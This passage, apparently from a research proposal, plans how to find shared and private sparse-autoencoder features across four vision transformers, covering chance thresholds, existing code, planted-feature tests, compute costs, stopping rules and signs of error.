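It takes less compute to group features by how often they fire and pool the shuffled scores within each group. Firing frequency matters because rare features tend to have the highest accidental correlations. With ten groups of about 614 features, 20 shuffles give each group more than 12,000 accidental best matches. If the threshold is set so that one in a thousand of these exceeds it, about six false matches would pass among 6,144 features. The matching function should return this threshold and the stability ceiling with every score, so that nobody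 omits them by accident.

The toolbox should report automatic scores for recognisability separately instead of averaging them, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that they don't agree.

### Why RankMe can't identify shared concepts

RankMe is a label-free score for self-supervised models, so it might seem an obvious component. It measures how evenly a model's activations spread over different directions. Let σₖ be the singular values of the table of activations, which give the spread along each principal direction, and let pₖ = σₖ / Σσ. Then

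RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The RankMe score is 1 if all the activations lie along one direction, and d if they spread evenly over d directions. A very low score suggests collapse, in which a model gives many different images nearly the same representation. Collapsed models usually do badly on other tasks, so RankMe can help researchers choose between training runs without labels.

But RankMe's score depends only on how much the activations vary in each direction, not on which images differ in that direction. The three earlier models each represent a different pair from colour, shape and texture, yet all score 2. Random noise spread evenly over 768 neurons would score close to 768, although it represents nothing. A low score is still a useful warning, because a collapsed model has few features for another model to match.

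### What existing code covers

*Overcomplete*, a Python library for finding concepts in vision models, is a good starting point for feature extraction. Version 0.3.0 has several kinds of SAE, three kinds of NMF, measures of dictionary quality and tools for displaying concepts. Its documentation recommends another library, ViT-Prisma, for recording activations. *saev* trains SAEs on vision transformers and includes a web app for browsing their features, which would help in preparing the recognition test.

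Newer code can link patch features to whole-image features. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, trained one SAE on CLIP's patch vectors and another on its image vectors, then learned which patch features make up each image feature. On photographs with labelled parts, the learned links matched those parts better than links based on co-occurrence (an F₁ of 0.89 against 0.71 with BatchTopK). This could help when one model represents a concept in its patch vectors and another only in its image vector.

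The same code can weaken a patch feature within a chosen region. However, it estimates the effect through the learned links instead of running the model's remaining layers, so it can't replace ablation.

For overall similarity, *calibrated-similarity* implements the method of Gröger and colleagues. One function calibrates the score for a single pair of layers, and another calibrates the best score over many layers. They tested the method on random data with 128 to 4,096 samples, and false positives stayed at or below 5%, which is the acceptance test above. The package accepts any similarity function, including one that averages the match scores of two sets of features, but that would give one threshold for the whole set rather than one for each feature.

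Dravid and colleagues have released neuron-matching code that is newer than the original *Rosetta Neurons* repository. It removes vectors that don't belong to any patch, such as class tokens. It also computes correlations in blocks and keeps only each neuron's best partners, so it never stores the full correlation table.

Mahner and colleagues published their dimensions as data. The loadings for all 162 models are 180 million numbers, which take up about 0.7 GB at 32-bit precision. To compare a new model with all of them, a researcher would only have to record its responses to the same 22,248 photographs and factorise the similarities between those responses.

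| Existing work | What it covers | What a researcher would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| *Overcomplete* | Feature extraction | Matching between models |
| *calibrated-similarity* | Overall similarity with chance thresholds | Thresholds for individual features, and stability ceilings |
| Code from Dravid and colleagues | Patch alignment and neuron matching | A minimum correlation, and features spread over several neurons |
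| RSVC code from Kondapaneni and colleagues | Matching by regression, and a replacement test | Extraction that doesn't group images by predicted class |
| Universal SAE code from Thasarathan and colleagues | A joint dictionary | Entries private to one model, and an untrained control |
| Dimensions from Mahner and colleagues | Ready-made comparisons with 162 models | Patch features, masked autoencoders and generators |

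No existing package seems to provide a stability ceiling for each feature, a recognition test that spans two models, or a record of labels.

Upkeep is another concern. *Overcomplete*'s release file was built with Python 3.14, so it dates from October 2025 or later, but two of its tutorials are still marked "coming soon". *calibrated-similarity* is only at version 0.1.1. Much of the rest is code released with a research paper, which often breaks when its dependencies change. The toolbox should pin the exact version of every dependency and rerun its acceptance tests after each update.

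### Testing the toolbox on planted features

Nobody knows which features real models share, so researchers can't use them to check whether the toolbox gives the right answer. They can check it on artificial activations, where they choose the shared features themselves.

Jiralerspong and Bricken built the closest existing test when they measured how many private concepts crosscoders miss. They gave each concept a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. For each data point, they switched on a few concepts, multiplied each one's direction by a random strength and added the results. Some concepts tended to occur together. For the second "model", they kept the same strengths but applied a random linear transformation to the directions, so its neurons didn't line up with the first model's. They counted a concept as recovered if a dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its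 direction, which a random direction in 256 dimensions would almost never reach.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic generator, but for only one model. It packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, the width of a ViT-Base, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features form a hierarchy, in which "golden retriever", for example, can be active only when "dog" is. To test for shared features, one could generate two sets of activations from the same active features, with different feature directions in each, and leave some features out of one set.

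Tests with these generators have already shown that good reconstruction is a poor test of an extractor. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three kinds of SAE captured 67% to 73% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs improve their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to check whether popular SAE quality scores track how well the SAEs recover those features. Researchers could check match scores in the same way.

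Other benchmarks cover parts of the problem. *ReSi* (2025) has six tests for 24 similarity measures, but these measures score whole representations. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) used vision models with known conceptual differences to test a way of displaying differences. RSVC's pink-square experiment planted one feature in photographs. Planting features in images tests more of the process, but researchers then know what is in the pictures without knowing exactly what each network learned. For instance, a masked autoencoder has to reconstruct a pink square whether or not the square helps identify a bird.

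A compromise would be to plant features in real activations. For a shared feature, one could choose a random direction in DINOv2 and another in SigLIP, then add both on the same 1% of patches. A private feature would be added to only one model's activations. The activations would otherwise stay realistic, and we would know exactly which planted features are shared. The planted features should be about as strong as typical SAE features, since very strong ones would be too easy to find.

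The score should count shared and private features separately. Suppose a researcher plants 1,000 shared features and 200 private ones. The toolbox reports 800 shared features, of which 760 are correct, and 150 private ones, of which 90 are correct. It has found 76% of the shared features, and 95% of the features it reports as shared are correct. It has found only 45% of the private features, and only 60% of those it reports as private are correct.

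An SAE that passes such a test may still fail on real models, because the artificial activations are sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, and real features may be more complicated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same point about their benchmark, arguing that an SAE which fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

### A plan for four models

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare Base-size versions of a supervised ViT-B/16, MAE, DINOv2 and SigLIP. If the supervised model was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it learned from the same photographs as the MAE, so differences between the two are easier to attribute to the training objective. DINOv2 and SigLIP learned from other images, so features unique to either could come from the data rather than the objective.

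The plan uses two random samples of 50,000 uncurated photographs, one for finding matches and the other for confirming them. The models with 16-pixel patches receive crops of 224 × 224 pixels. DINOv2 has 14-pixel patches, so it receives the same crops shrunk to 196 × 196 pixels, which gives the same 14-by-14 grid without interpolation. Shrinking loses a little detail, and the laboratory should check on a small sample that interpolating from the 224-pixel grid gives similar matches. The MAE receives the whole image, with no patches hidden.

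| Quantity for one sample | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 50,000 × 196 | 9.8 million |
| One layer's activations in 16-bit | 9.8 million × 768 × 2 bytes | 15 GB |
| Three layers of four models | 12 × 15 GB | 181 GB |
| Neurons per model | 12 layers × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| All neurons' activations in 16-bit | 9.8 million × 36,864 × 2 bytes | 723 GB per model |
| Correlations per pair of models | 36,864 × 36,864 | 1.36 billion |
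| Table of correlations in 32-bit | 1.36 billion × 4 bytes | 5.4 GB |

The layer outputs are small enough to store, but storing every neuron's activations for four models would take almost 3 TB. It's easier to run two models on the same batch of images, update the table of correlations and discard the activations. This takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per pair of models, or four to five minutes on a graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations a second. Pairing each image with the next one in the batch gives a shuffled baseline at the same time, but uses another 5.4 GB of memory and about doubles the computation.

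The work would then go as follows:

1. Run the acceptance tests, including the planted features.
2. Record layers 4, 8 and 11 of each model on both samples. Put an untrained ViT through every later step as a control.
3. Compute calibrated overall similarity for the six pairs of models, using the average of each image's patch vectors because SigLIP has no class token.
4. Match single neurons, with a minimum correlation as well as the mutual rule.
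5. Train three SAEs with different random starts for each recorded layer, or 36 for the trained models, each with 6,144 entries and 32 active per patch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train an SAE with 4,096 entries on 200 million vectors in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 graphics card. At that rate, 36 SAEs with ten passes through the data would take about seven to nine hours.
6. Match the SAE features between models by best correlation, and also predict each feature from the other models' neurons. Twenty shuffles for all six pairs would take about two hours.
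7. Test 120 features with people: 40 shared by all four models, 40 shared by two or three, and 40 private ones. For the 80 shared features, repeat the test with new photographs selected by the matching feature in another model. With 30 answers per feature each time, this takes 6,000 answers, or about $750 at the price that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated.
8. Remove the same features from the models and compare the effects on nearest neighbours, using features that fire equally often.
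9. Complete the label record, which here would include the supervised ViT's class names, SigLIP's captions and the curated collections behind DINOv2's training data.

Each SAE feature is classed as shared, private or undecided. It is shared with another model if its best correlation there is at least 0.5 on the second sample, exceeds the chance threshold, and is clearly higher than its best correlation in the untrained network. It is private if it correlates at 0.8 or more with a counterpart in both other SAEs from its own model, but below 0.3 with every feature and neuron in the other models. All other features are undecided. These cut-offs are suggestions, and the laboratory can use the planted features to adjust them before it looks at real results.

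For the recognition test, 22 correct answers out of 30 is a reasonable pass mark. An unrecognisable feature would pass by guessing 0.8% of the time. A feature that people predict with 80% accuracy would pass 87% of the time.

The laboratory should also decide in advance when to stop:

- If the toolbox finds fewer than 70% of the planted shared features, or more than 10% of its reported matches are wrong, don't go on to real models.
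- If two trained models are no more similar than chance, look for a mistake in the crops or the order of the images. Even pairs of vision and language models scored above chance in Gröger and colleagues' test.
- If fewer than half of a model's features reappear in its other SAEs, try a smaller dictionary or more images. If two attempts fail, report shared features only.
- Increase the number of images in steps of 10,000 until 95% of matches survive the next step. In Dravid and colleagues' test, this kind of stability took about 50,000 images.
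- Collect the planned number of human answers and no more. Adding answers until a feature passes would produce false positives.

The main results could fit in two tables for each layer. All the numbers in these two are invented as an illustration.

| Model | Shared with all three others | Shared with one or two | Private | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 610 | 1,240 | 290 | 4,004 |
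| MAE | 480 | 900 | 520 | 4,244 |
| DINOv2 | 650 | 1,310 | 410 | 3,774 |
| SigLIP | 590 | 1,150 | 450 | 3,954 |

| Group | Features tested | People recognise | People recognise across two models | Same effect when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four | 40 | 31 | 27 | 18 |
| Shared by two or three | 40 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Private | 40 | 15 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In this invented case, the supervised ViT shares 1,850 of the 2,140 features that have a clear verdict, or 86%. But those 1,850 features are only 30% of its dictionary, because 65% of the dictionary is undecided. Either percentage would be misleading without the other. The number of private features is probably too low, since a feature has to reappear in three SAEs to count as private.

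### Signs that something has gone wrong

Some mistakes produce results that look like discoveries. Most of them leave a recognisable pattern:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Wider models always appear more similar | Too few images, or an uncalibrated score |
| Matched features respond mainly at the centre of the image | The features track position, and the shuffle moved patches instead of whole images |
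| Two features match over whole images but not over patches | Misaligned grids, or patch positions that summarise the whole image |
| Trained models match an untrained network almost as well as each other | The matches reflect colour, brightness or position |
| The SAE rebuilds activations well, but its features change with every random start | The dictionary is too large or had too little data |
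| Nearly every entry in a joint dictionary is shared, but overall similarity is low | The training loss favours shared entries |
| Many matches vanish on uncurated photographs | The first set of images was balanced by class |
| People recognise a feature from its top images but not from moderate ones | Several concepts share the feature |
| Removing a recognisable feature has no effect | Other features make up for it, or the model doesn't use it |
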